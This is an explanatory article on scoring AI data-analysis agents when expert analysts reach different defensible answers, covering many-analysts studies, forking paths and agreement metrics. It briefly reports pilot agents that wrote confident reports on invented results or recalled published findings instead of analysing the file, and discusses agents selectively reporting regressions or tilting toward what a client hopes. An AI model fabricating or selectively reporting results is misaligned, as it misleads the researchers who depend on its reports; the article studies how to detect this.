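# Evaluating AI analysts when expert analysts reach different defensible conclusions

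## Why an answer key fails when several analyses are defensible

An AI analyst is an agent built on a large language model (LLM) that receives data and a question, writes and runs its own analysis code, and reports a conclusion. Developers have mostly tested such agents by working out the right answer beforehand and checking whether the agent's answer matches it. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for open-ended data analysis, gives a typical item from the older tests, an instruction to calculate the mean and standard deviation of one named column. An answer key works well for that kind of item but badly for the questions researchers usually bring to data, such as whether a policy changed how people behave, because competent experts often answer those differently without any of them having made a clear mistake. The evidence for this comes from many-analysts studies, in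 which independent teams answer the same question with the same data. A recent one, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covered 100 published studies.

Researchers already hand this work to agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, conducted in February and March 2026. Twenty percent of them, and 39% of the economists, used a coding agent (a tool that writes and runs analysis code by itself) more than once a week. Anthropic sells the most popular of these tools and recruited respondents by offering access to it, so the true share was probably lower at the time, though it may well have risen since.

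### From a data file to a verdict

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 analyses with four models released in 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Qwen3 235B). Their set-up is reasonably representative of an AI analyst's work. The agent gets a data file, a hypothesis in ordinary language and the name of the quantity to estimate, along with a Python session, a command line and a file editor. It inspects and cleans the variables, handles missing values, then picks and runs a statistical model, often revising earlier steps. It has at most an hour and 250 messages to submit its code and a written report, and no human intervenes.

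Suppose a town runs an evening reading programme for ten-year-olds. It has more applicants than places, so it draws lots to decide who gets in. A year later all the applicants are due to sit a reading test, but some miss it. The question for an analyst is whether the programme helped.

The *estimand* is the exact quantity the analyst sets out to estimate. Take it to be the average difference, in test points, that the offer of a place makes across all the children who applied. An *estimate* is the number that a particular analysis yields for it. Between the two lie *forks*, points where an analyst can defend two or more options. One fork concerns the children who missed the test: the analyst can leave them out, or fill in their scores from earlier tests and attendance records. Another concerns control variables, the characteristics that the analysis holds constant: last year's reading score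 alone, or that score plus age and family income. A *specification* is one complete set of choices, one at every fork. Two forks with two options each make four specifications. (Ten such forks would make 1,024.)

| Missing scores | Control variables | Estimate (points) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | Last year's score | 2.8 | 0.4 to 5.2 | 0.02 |
| Leave out | Last year's score, age, income | 2.5 | 0.1 to 4.9 | 0.04 |
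| Fill in | Last year's score | 2.1 | −0.3 to 4.5 | 0.08 |
| Fill in | Last year's score, age, income | 1.9 | −0.5 to 4.3 | 0.11 |

*All figures in this table are invented.*

The *confidence interval* in the top row, 0.4 to 5.2, is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well if the statistical model is right. The "95%" describes the method, not this particular interval. If analysts repeatedly computed such intervals in valid applications, 95% of them would on average contain the true effect (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*).

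The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the programme had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. People often misread it as the probability that the programme has no effect. Besides the mathematical assumptions, Greenland and colleagues include the assumption that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analysis to present.

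By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as statistically significant, so the results in the top two rows are significant and those in the bottom two are not. The *verdict* is the analyst's statement on whether the data support the hypothesis. Most analysts would write "supported" for the top two rows and "not supported" for the bottom two.

### What the key would reward

Suppose the person who sets the test ran the analysis in the top row, so the key reads "2.8, supported". Nothing in the data or the question singles out that row, so the key measures agreement with the test-setter's habits. An agent that makes each analytic choice by tossing a coin will match the number one time in four and the verdict half the time, while a careful agent with good reasons for filling in the missing scores will fail every time.

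If the key accepts all four rows, an estimate of 2.5 passes however the agent reached it. The agent might have merged two files wrongly, so that some children count twice. It might have compared the children who came every week with everybody else, which loses the benefit of the lottery's random assignment, since keen children probably read more anyway. It might also have made the number up. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found agents that wrote confident reports on wholly invented results, and others that recalled the published findings of a well-known study instead of analysing the file they were given. An evaluator who uses a wider key therefore also needs a way to tell errors from defensible choices.

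A *defensible analysis* is one in which competent reviewers find no major methodological error, whether or not they would have chosen it themselves. Ordinary practice varies a great deal. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) looked through roughly 30 articles in one journal to see how psychologists discard reaction times that are too fast to be real. Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, some dropped times more than two standard deviations from the mean, and others dropped times under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong. Simmons and colleagues call this latitude *researcher degrees of freedom*, meaning the many decisions about data collection, exclusions, measures and controls that a study leaves to the researcher.

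Telling errors from defensible choices takes expert judgment, and experts don't fully agree on that either. For *BLADE*, Gu and colleagues had 11 experienced analysts mark one another's decisions as justified or unjustified. Agreement was 75% on how to transform the data and 80% on which concepts belonged in the analysis. For their multiple-choice questions, they counted a decision as justifiable only if every expert accepted it, and as unjustifiable if a majority rejected it. Decisions that only a minority of experts reject fit neither rule, and no scoring scheme can eliminate them. Some decisions, such as counting the same children twice, are still clear errors.

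### Forking paths

An answer key gives no basis for choosing between several defensible analyses. Another problem concerns how an analyst chooses one.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish three ways an analyst can arrive at a p-value. In their notation, *y* is the data, *φ* is the set of analytic choices (exclusions, coding, controls, which comparison to make) and *T* is the test statistic from which the p-value is calculated. An analyst who fixes *φ* before seeing any data computes *T(y; φ)*, and the p-value then has its textbook meaning. An analyst who goes fishing computes *T* under many different sets of choices and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken focus on a third case, *T(y; φ(y))*, in which the analyst runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently.

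Even a single test can have an inflated false-positive rate if the analyst chooses it after seeing the data. Suppose the reading programme has no effect, and the analyst looks at the averages before deciding what to test. If the clearer gap is among the boys, she tests the boys, reasoning that boys of that age read less at home and have more to gain. If it is among the girls, she tests the girls, reasoning that they attended more regularly. Either choice is sensible, and she runs only one test. But she will report a significant effect whenever either group's result would have been significant. For two independent groups with a 5% chance each, the probability of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With five groups it is nearly 23%. These are the same false-positive rates she would have if she tested every group and kept the best result.

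Real studies give analysts more choices than this. Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no true effect, using 15,000 samples for each scenario, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% level. When researchers could choose between two related outcome measures or their average, the rate was 9.5%. When they could also choose the sample size, whether to control for gender and whether to drop an experimental condition, it rose to 60.7%. Simmons and colleagues also used these freedoms in a study of real participants and got a significant result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger.

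Analysts may not notice when the data influence their choice of test. Gelman and Loken compare two papers, published in the same psychology journal in the same year, that relate women's behaviour to the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6–14 with all other days; the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Each team found significance with its own rule, and each could have cited the literature for the other's. In reply to an earlier criticism, the first team said it had set out to test one specific hypothesis and had not searched the data for significant results. Gelman and Loken believe this, but argue that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and that the data can determine which of them gets tested even when every step feels to the analysts like the only reasonable one.

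A p-value is a claim about data that never existed, so it is fair to fault an analysis that relies on one for what its author would have done with different data. A researcher can also answer that the analysis naturally followed the data, since a paper should report what turned up. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this answer, but accepting it means giving up the p-value as evidence. They add that the problem is worst where effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy. With a large effect and good data, most analysis choices lead to the same conclusion.

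Deliberate *p-hacking* means running many analyses and reporting those that reach significance. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, introduced by Wasserstein and Lazar in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, asks researchers to disclose how many analyses they ran and how they chose which to report. This exposes p-hacking, but Gelman (2016) replied in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that disclosure isn't enough, because a valid p-value also depends on which analyses the researcher would have done on other data.

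The distinction also applies to AI analysts. If an agent runs eight regressions and reports one, its session log will contain all eight, but if it looks at the averages and then runs one regression, the log will show no sign of a problem. An evaluator can still find out what the agent would have done with other data by altering the data and running the agent again, which is mostly impossible with a human researcher.

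### Three sources of disagreement

When two analysts disagree, they may have been estimating different things. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, urge researchers to define the target quantity without reference to any statistical model, and few do. Kowall and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, list what a full definition has to specify in a trial: the population, the treatment, the outcome, the handling of events that intervene, and the summary measure. Their analysts were all asked whether marital status influences the incidence of heart disease. Analyses of a snapshot in time suggested that people who never married had a lower risk, while analyses that followed people over the years suggested a higher one. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*,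 recount one possible reason, which is that never-married men may be more likely to die after a cardiovascular event, and a snapshot leaves out people who have died. The choice of control variables made little difference, though one would expect it to matter a good deal. It would be a mistake to mark either group wrong against the other's answer, because the word "influence" left room for both readings.

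Analysts can also agree on the estimand but disagree about how to estimate it, as in the four rows of the invented table. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance to isolate this kind of disagreement. One of their tasks asked whether people who watch more television news show a closer link between their ideology and their policy positions. Even among runs that another LLM had screened for methodological validity and passed, the estimates ranged from negative to positive.

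Analysts can also arrive at nearly the same number and draw opposite verdicts from it. In one many-analysts study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele, 2023) re-examined the results and found that 25% of the estimates were significant and negative, 17% were significant and positive, and 58% were not significant, yet 90% were within 0.037 standard deviations of zero. *Reply to Mathur et al* (Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke, who led the original study, 2023) agreed that the effects were consistently small, but pointed out that 28.5% of the teams' conclusions called the hypothesis supported. Much of the disagreement in that study was over where to draw a line through a narrow range of estimates. In the invented table, too, every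 effect between 0.4 and 4.3 points lies inside all four intervals, yet the verdicts split two and two.

An evaluator who scores only verdicts will not distinguish between these cases. When analysts estimate different quantities because they read the question differently, the evaluator needs to ask a sharper question or mark each reading separately. When they estimate the same quantity but analyze the data differently, the evaluator needs to describe the range of results that defensible specifications produce. When they reach similar estimates but different verdicts, the evaluator needs to mark the estimate and the verdict separately.

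### What there is to score

An evaluator can score an AI analyst's result, its decisions and its recorded work. Suppose an agent reports that the reading programme raised scores by 2.8 points and that the hypothesis is supported. The evaluator can compare that result with what experts concluded, provided the scoring allows for their disagreement. The evaluator can also check whether experts accept the agent's decisions, such as leaving out the absent children, regardless of the estimate they led to. The code, outputs and intermediate steps can show whether the agent computed 2.8 and how many other estimates it saw first.

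The evaluator can also check where the result falls among the alternatives. A figure of 2.8 is the highest of the four, but checking that one analysis won't show this. Finding it out requires a *multiverse analysis*, which runs all the defensible specifications, or a large sample of them, and reports the distribution of results. Finally, the evaluator can give the agent the same file again and mention that the town council is hoping for good news. If the agent filled in the missing scores the first time but leaves those children out the second time, the change is a problem even though both analyses are defensible.

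## How much human analysts disagree, and how much of it is defensible

Many-analysts studies became widely known through one about football. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of players and referees and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means that skin colour makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and nine found no significant effect.

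The teams roughly agreed on the direction of the effects but disagreed widely about their size, so these figures can be read as consensus or as disagreement. The same is true of later studies. An evaluator who wants to judge AI analysts against the range of human results also needs to know how much of that range comes from defensible choices, and how much from mistakes or different readings of the question.

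### How far apart the answers are

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. The teams answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular region tracked a particular feature of the task. The review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that no two teams prepared the images in the same way. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority answer, where an even split would be half. Yet teams that gave different answers had often produced very similar intermediate maps of brain activity. A scan covers thousands of locations, so analysts have to correct for the number of tests, which they can do in several ways. Kowall and colleagues, in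 *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, list the choice of correction and the choice of software among the reasons for the teams' mixed results.

The 73 teams in the immigration study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), also got similar estimates but reached different verdicts. As Mathur and colleagues point out, the verdicts closely followed whether a team's estimates were significant. But a team's results did not fully determine its verdict. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), who had AI agents repeat the study, report in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the deviance (a measure of variation for categories) in the teams' conclusions.

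How much analysts disagree also depends on how clear the pattern in the data is. Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) let 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists choose between two datasets. One concerned whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings, and the other whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. Jonas Lembrechts, an ecologist who took part, describes the results in Utrecht University's *The same dataset analysed by different researchers*. Most teams that analysed the blue tit data found an effect in the same direction but differed over its strength. The eucalyptus data contained no convincing relationship, but about a third of the researchers reported one, some positive and some negative.

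Organisers who want to show that analytic choices matter may pick messy data and contentious questions, so none of this shows how fragile ordinary findings are. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues investigated that in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They took 100 studies from a stratified random sample of articles published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, and picked one claim from each. Then 457 analysts reanalysed the original data, at least five to a claim. Each analyst first tested the claim in whatever way seemed best and stated a single conclusion, then produced one statistic that the organisers could compare with one in the original paper. When several statistics in the paper could serve for the comparison, the organisers narrowed this second task with instructions on matters such as exclusions, but they never prescribed a statistical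 model.

The estimates often failed to match, even with those instructions. Aczel and colleagues measured effects with Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation, and counted a reanalysis as matching if its estimate was within 0.05 of the original. By this test, 34% of the reanalyses matched. The test is strict, since researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. With a tolerance of 0.20, 57% matched.

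The conclusions held up better. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% found the opposite effect. On 34 of the 100 claims, every reanalyst agreed with the original paper, and on 80, more than half did. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, a group of five would all agree with the original paper only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). So the disagreement was concentrated in the more fragile claims, while others survived almost any analysis a competent person tried.

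The reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects, with a median *d* of 0.35, compared with 0.43 in the original papers. The original researchers may have leaned towards large effects, or the reanalysts towards small ones. The sampling probably contributed too, because claims were included only if the original result was statistically significant, which favours papers whose authors happened to choose an analysis that gave a large estimate.

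### The nonstandard error

A *standard error* describes how much an estimate would vary if a researcher repeated one analysis on fresh samples from the same population. It doesn't include variation from the choice of analysis. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) measured that variation in *Nonstandard Errors*. They call it the *nonstandard error*, which is the spread of estimates across researchers who test the same hypothesis on the same sample. It would be zero if all researchers agreed on one best analysis.

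In their model, researcher *j* reports an estimate *X*ⱼ = *e*ⱼ + *ε*ⱼ, where *e*ⱼ is the value this researcher's chosen analysis would give with unlimited data and *ε*ⱼ is sampling error. The nonstandard error is the interquartile range of the reported estimates, Q₀.₇₅ − Q₀.₂₅, which is the width of their middle half. As the sample and the number of researchers grow, it approaches the interquartile range of the *e*ⱼ alone. Outliers would make a standard deviation useless here. One team reported that market efficiency had changed by 74,491% a year, while the median estimate was −1.1%.

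The data were 720 million records of trades in futures on the EuroStoxx 50, a European share index, over 17 years. Each of 164 teams estimated six yearly trends and gave a standard error for each. To put the two kinds of error on the same scale, Menkveld and colleagues multiplied the median standard error for market efficiency by 1.35, because the middle half of a normal distribution is 1.35 standard deviations wide. The table applies the same conversion to all six trends.

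| Yearly change in | Nonstandard error | Median standard error | Standard error × 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 6.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Realised bid-ask spread (what market-makers earn on a trade) | 7.5 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Realised bid-ask spread on clients' orders | 5.9 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Market orders as a share of clients' orders | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
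| Clients' gross trading revenue | 21.4 | 9.7 | 13.1 |

*All figures are in percentage points and come from the first round, before any feedback.*

The choice of analysis and sampling add similar amounts of spread to the estimates. The choice of analysis adds about twice as much as sampling does for market efficiency, and a little over half as much for clients' share of volume. Someone who reads a single paper sees only the spread from sampling. Even that is uncertain, because the teams' standard errors also differed. For market efficiency, the middle half of them ranged from 0.5 to 9.3. In a survey that paid for accuracy, the teams mostly underestimated how far apart their estimates would be.

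*P*-hacking is unlikely to explain the spread, since every team that finished was guaranteed co-authorship whatever it found. But not all of the spread is defensible. An agency that certifies research code tried to reproduce each team's results, and most of the code reproduced them either almost perfectly or hardly at all. One of the choices that mattered most was how to measure growth. Some teams estimated yearly trends from daily ratios, which can add a great deal of noise, while others avoided the problem by using logarithms. If a quantity falls from 100 to 50 one day and returns to 100 the next, the daily ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average of 1.25 looks like growth of 25% a day, though the quantity hasn't grown. Menkveld and colleagues count the difference between these methods as variation between analysis paths, but a strict reviewer might well call using daily ratios a mistake.

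Peer feedback narrowed the spread. After the first round, two anonymous evaluators commented on each team's paper, and the team could revise its analysis. Then every team saw the five best-rated papers, with names removed, and could revise again. In the last round, teams could report whatever estimate they now believed, even without code that produced it. By the end, the nonstandard error had fallen by 47.2% and the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles by 68.2%, though no single round had a statistically significant effect on the nonstandard error.

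Error correction may explain only part of this narrowing. A reviewer's comments can expose a mistake, but a team that has just seen the five favourite papers may also move towards them out of deference, which would shrink the spread even if those papers were no closer to the truth.

### Expertise and quality

Most of the evidence is against the idea that outlying answers come from weaker analysts. Silberzahn and colleagues found that expertise did little to explain the differences between their teams. Aczel and colleagues saw no pattern by self-rated statistical expertise, although nearly everyone rated themselves highly, which makes a pattern hard to detect. In the finance study, a one-standard-deviation increase in team quality (a composite of publications, seniority, experience and team size) was associated with a 2.8% larger nonstandard error. However, higher-quality teams were less likely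 to report extreme values.

Experience did matter in functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures brain activity with light, according to *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025). Kowall and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of the football data in which teams whose peers had more confidence in them got more similar results.

The quality of an analysis may predict disagreement better than the analyst's credentials, but the studies conflict. Menkveld and colleagues found that the nonstandard error was a third smaller when evaluators' ratings were one standard deviation higher, and a quarter smaller when reproducibility was one standard deviation higher. In the ecology study, reviewers rated the outlying analyses no worse than the rest. In the 100-study project, analyses rated as medium quality upheld the original conclusions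 somewhat more often than those rated as high quality, though this may be noise. The finance result may differ because the data were huge and awkward, which left more room for plain mistakes that reviewers could catch than a file of nestling weights does.

### Vague questions and data preparation

In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021), Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argue that the teams in the football study got different answers mainly because they were answering different questions. Asking whether referees are "more likely" to give darker-skinned players red cards could mean asking whether those players receive more of them, for whatever reason, or whether a referee would treat two players differently if they played in the same position and committed the same foul. An analyst should leave playing position out of the model for the first question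 but probably include it for the second. Auspurg and Brüderl found four interpretations among the teams. When they fixed one estimand and carefully chose the controls it required, the results varied little.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, made a related objection to the immigration study. The teams had two measures of immigration, the number of foreign-born residents and the rate of arrival, and six measures of support for social policy, from pensions to housing. Someone who relates new arrivals to support for public housing is testing a different hypothesis from someone who relates the foreign-born share to support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in the social sciences, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suited to it, and had never set out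 to find the best test. That is a fair defence of the study as a description of how research is done, but Engzell's objection still applies if the spread of results is used as a benchmark, because the spread mixes several estimands.

The finance study partly supports the critics. Market efficiency is an abstract notion, and the teams measured it at very different time scales, some comparing seconds with minutes and others days with months. The short scales tended to show efficiency falling, while some of the long ones showed it rising. Calculating clients' share of volume is close to simple arithmetic, and the nonstandard error was less than a fifth as large as for market efficiency. Even so, 38 of the 164 teams gave estimates of clients' share that differed significantly from the median, after a conservative correction for the number of tests.

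In the 100-study project, the reanalysts unanimously upheld the original conclusion for nearly half of the experimental studies but less than a third of the observational ones. Experimental data leave less room for interpretation than observational data, which may explain the difference.

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues, 2025), 146 teams estimated the same effect three times, with the task more specific each time. The effect was how much eligibility for DACA, a US programme that lets some immigrants who arrived illegally as children work legally, changed the chance of having a full-time job. In the first round the teams had few constraints, and the interquartile range of their estimates was 3.1 percentage points. In the second round the organisers prescribed a research design, and the range rose to 4.0 points, largely because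 many teams didn't follow the prescription exactly. In the third round the organisers also supplied cleaned data, and the range fell to 2.4 points.

Data preparation therefore seems to matter more than the attention it gets in published papers suggests. The sample sizes also support this, with an interquartile range of about 295,000 people in the first round, 29,000 in the second and practically zero in the third. In an earlier and much smaller study, *The influence of hidden researcher decisions in applied microeconomics* (Huntington-Klein and colleagues, 2021), up to seven economists replicated each of two published results. No two of them had the same sample size, and their estimates varied by three to four times the typical standard error. A published paper would probably leave out many of the decisions that caused these differences.

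A more precise question is still useful, but analysts may not follow it. Even with the same design and data, about three quarters of the original spread remained.

### Prior beliefs

Before the immigration teams began their analysis, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau and colleagues then used a regression to test whether the answers predicted the estimates, controlling for many features of each team's statistical model. They found no significant effect of beliefs. About 95% of the variation remained unexplained, and they called it idiosyncratic.

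Four years later, Breznau changed his mind about whether researchers' beliefs affect their results. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) argue that the earlier regression could not have detected the most likely kind of bias. If researchers who favour immigration tend to choose a measure that gives positive results, their views affect the estimate through that choice. A regression that compares only teams with the same measure removes this effect, so it may show no effect of beliefs even when there is one.

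Borjas and Breznau therefore left the design features out, and controlled instead for team size, skill, experience and academic discipline. On this analysis, pro-immigration teams found more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes than anti-immigration teams did. The difference was 0.085 points, with a standard error of 0.031, which is equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the estimates. Five design choices accounted for 68% of it:

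- whether to combine the survey's questions about different programmes into one index
- whether to measure immigration as a stock of residents or a flow of arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 wave of the survey

The difference came from combinations of choices, with no single choice contributing much. Other participants had rated each team's design from a description, without seeing its results or knowing whose it was. They rated moderate teams' designs higher than those of either committed camp.

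The evidence is weak in places, as Borjas and Breznau partly acknowledge. Only 9 of the 71 teams in their analysis counted as anti-immigration. Researchers' politics were not randomly assigned, so something else about those teams might explain the result. The gap is also much smaller, at 0.033 points, before adjusting for discipline. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) put the human gap at 0.028 among 42 teams in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, a study that gave AI agents opposing personas and the same data.

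Auspurg and Brüderl criticized that adjustment in their comment, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026). They reproduce the published numbers but attribute them to a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradict the ideology hypothesis. With those teams restored, the effect is no longer significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026) explains that each of the four teams was alone in its disciplinary category, so a regression that compares teams within categories had no other team to compare it with. According to the same post, Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models and found a significant effect in three, namely the preferred model of Borjas and Breznau and two close variants. A reader's comment under the post raises the more basic doubt that it isn't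 obvious which result a pro-immigration researcher would hope for, since some libertarians favour immigration because they expect it to weaken support for the welfare state.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and see no reason to correct their conclusions. They had already run a multiverse analysis with 883 models and found an effect at the 10% significance level in 88% of them. Two pairs of researchers thus each ran a large set of specifications on the same 71 teams and got nearly opposite results, presumably because they disagree about which specifications to include.

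The claim that ideology shifted the estimates in this study is too fragile to rely on. But the criticism of the earlier null finding is sound, because a regression that holds design choices constant can't rule out a bias that works through those choices. The effect of human analysts' prior beliefs on their estimates is therefore unknown.

### The human spread as a benchmark

No study cleanly measures how much human disagreement is defensible. The closest evidence comes from the two experiments designed to reduce disagreement. About half of the nonstandard error in finance remained after peer feedback, and about three quarters of the spread among the economists remained once they had the same design and the same clean data. These figures are rough indications, because neither intervention removed all the errors and nothing else. They suggest that a large part of the disagreement would remain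 among careful people who understood the question in the same way. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, are more optimistic that better practice can reduce disagreement, and trace part of the variability in these studies to three avoidable pitfalls.

An evaluator who takes the raw human spread as the range of acceptable answers will therefore accept some mistakes and some answers to other questions. Peer review is only a limited safeguard against the mistakes. The reviewers in the 100-study project judged whether an analysis was within what the scientific community would consider appropriate, which is close to the definition of a defensible analysis used here. But they worked from descriptions of the method and results and did not check the analysts' scripts, so an analyst who described a sensible method and then merged two files wrongly could still have passed.

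The human range may be too narrow in other respects. The reanalysts of the 100 studies had the original papers, and some may have followed the published analysis more closely than they otherwise would have. The immigration teams all began by reproducing an earlier study that had found no effect, which may be one reason so many of their estimates are near zero. An AI analyst that starts from the data alone could land outside the human range because it hasn't seen an earlier analysis.

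Many published studies also lack the numbers needed to compare them. Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, looked for many-analysts studies in the social sciences that gave one effect size and one standard error per analyst, in the same units, and found three. The brain-imaging study did not qualify because its main outcome was a set of yes-or-no answers. The immigration study did not qualify either, because teams reported several results for the same hypothesis and it wasn't clear which to use.

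The chance that an AI analyst's result falls outside the range of expert results also depends on the number of experts. Suppose five experts have analysed a dataset, and an AI analyst's answers are statistically indistinguishable from theirs. Each of the six results is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest, so the AI analyst's result will fall outside the experts' range two times in six. With *n* experts the chance is 2/(*n* + 1), or about 7% for the 29 football teams and about 1% for the 164 finance teams. Most of the claims in the 100-study project had only five reanalysts, so an evaluator who failed every AI analyst outside their range would fail a third of those that were as good as the experts.

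## Metrics for verdicts and grades on which experts disagree

Suppose ten experts each analyse the data from the reading programme. Six conclude that the data support the hypothesis that the programme helped, and four conclude that they don't. Reviewers find no major error in any of the ten analyses. An AI analyst then gives a verdict, and an evaluator has to score it.

Evaluators face the same problem when they test an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or screens another system's work. They usually compare the judge's grades with those of human experts. But if six experts pass an analysis and four fail it, the grade the judge should have given isn't obvious.

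### Agreement with the majority

The usual solution is to treat the majority answer as correct. An agent that always answers "supported", without opening the data file, then scores 1.0 on this question. An expert drawn at random has an expected score of only 0.6, because six of the ten chose the majority answer. Leaving that expert's own vote out of the count doesn't change these scores, because the other nine still favour "supported", by 5 to 4 or 6 to 3.

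Comparing the agent with individual experts doesn't help much, because the constant agent agrees with 60% of them, while only 21 of the 45 possible pairs of experts (47%) agree with each other. So if a model agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other, that is weak evidence that it judges well. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a similar level of agreement on HealthBench, a benchmark of AI answers to medical questions. Agreement among physicians and agreement between physicians and GPT-4.1 as a grader both ranged from 55% to 75%. GPT-4.1 may have graded well, but a model could also reach these figures by learning which grade is usually more popular.

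### Matching the distribution of answers

A *soft label* replaces the single correct answer with the proportions in which experts gave each answer, here 0.6 for "supported" and 0.4 for "not supported". The evaluator then measures how far the agent's probabilities are from these proportions. A simple measure is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is ½(|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4 for the constant agent and 0 for an agent that reports a 60% chance of "supported".

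| | Score against the majority | Distance from the experts' distribution | Chance of agreeing with a random expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "supported" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Reports 60% for "supported" | 1.0 if rounded to a verdict | 0 | 0.60 if rounded |
| Tosses a 60/40 coin | 0.6 | 0 over many tosses | 0.52 |
| One of the ten experts | 0.6 | 0.48 on average | 0.47 (with another expert) |

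This metric can give a perfect score to an agent that ignores the data. If experts split 6–4 in favor of "supported", an agent that randomly answers "supported" in 60% of its runs matches their distribution exactly. Testing on more questions can expose such an agent, provided the experts split differently on different questions. Suppose they split 6–4 on half the questions and unanimously say "supported" on the rest. The random agent's average distance from the experts' distribution is then 0.2, the same as that of an agent that always answers "supported". An agent that reports 60% on the split questions and 100% on the others has an average distance of 0.

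An individual expert scores worst of all, because a single verdict is far from a divided distribution. Matching the distribution means predicting a poll of experts, which is a different skill from analysing data. Kang and Mussmann (2026) similarly point out in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* that soft metrics measure whether a model's output distribution matches the human one, not the quality of its decisions.

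The score also depends on the choice of distance. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, sums *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the answers, where *p* is the share of experts who chose an answer and *q* is the agent's probability for it. The constant agent assigns zero probability to a verdict that four experts hold, so its divergence is infinite. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant, stays finite.

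### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can be high simply because one answer is common. Most coefficients that correct for this have the form (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ)/(1 − *A*ₑ), where *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cautions that *A*ₑ comes from a model of how raters would have answered without the agreement of interest, rather than from separate observation. The coefficients differ in which model they use.

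*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance, which it calculates from how often each rater uses each answer. If an expert calls 60 of 100 hypotheses supported and the constant agent calls all 100 supported, they agree on 60. The expected agreement is also 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6, so kappa is 0. It is 0 for any rater who always gives the same answer, however common that answer is. *Krippendorff's alpha* applies a similar correction to any number of raters and works even when some raters skip items. It is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

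These coefficients describe a set of questions, not individual questions. If ten experts split 6–4 in favour of "supported" on every question in a large set, alpha is about −0.1, because their verdicts give no information about how the questions differ.

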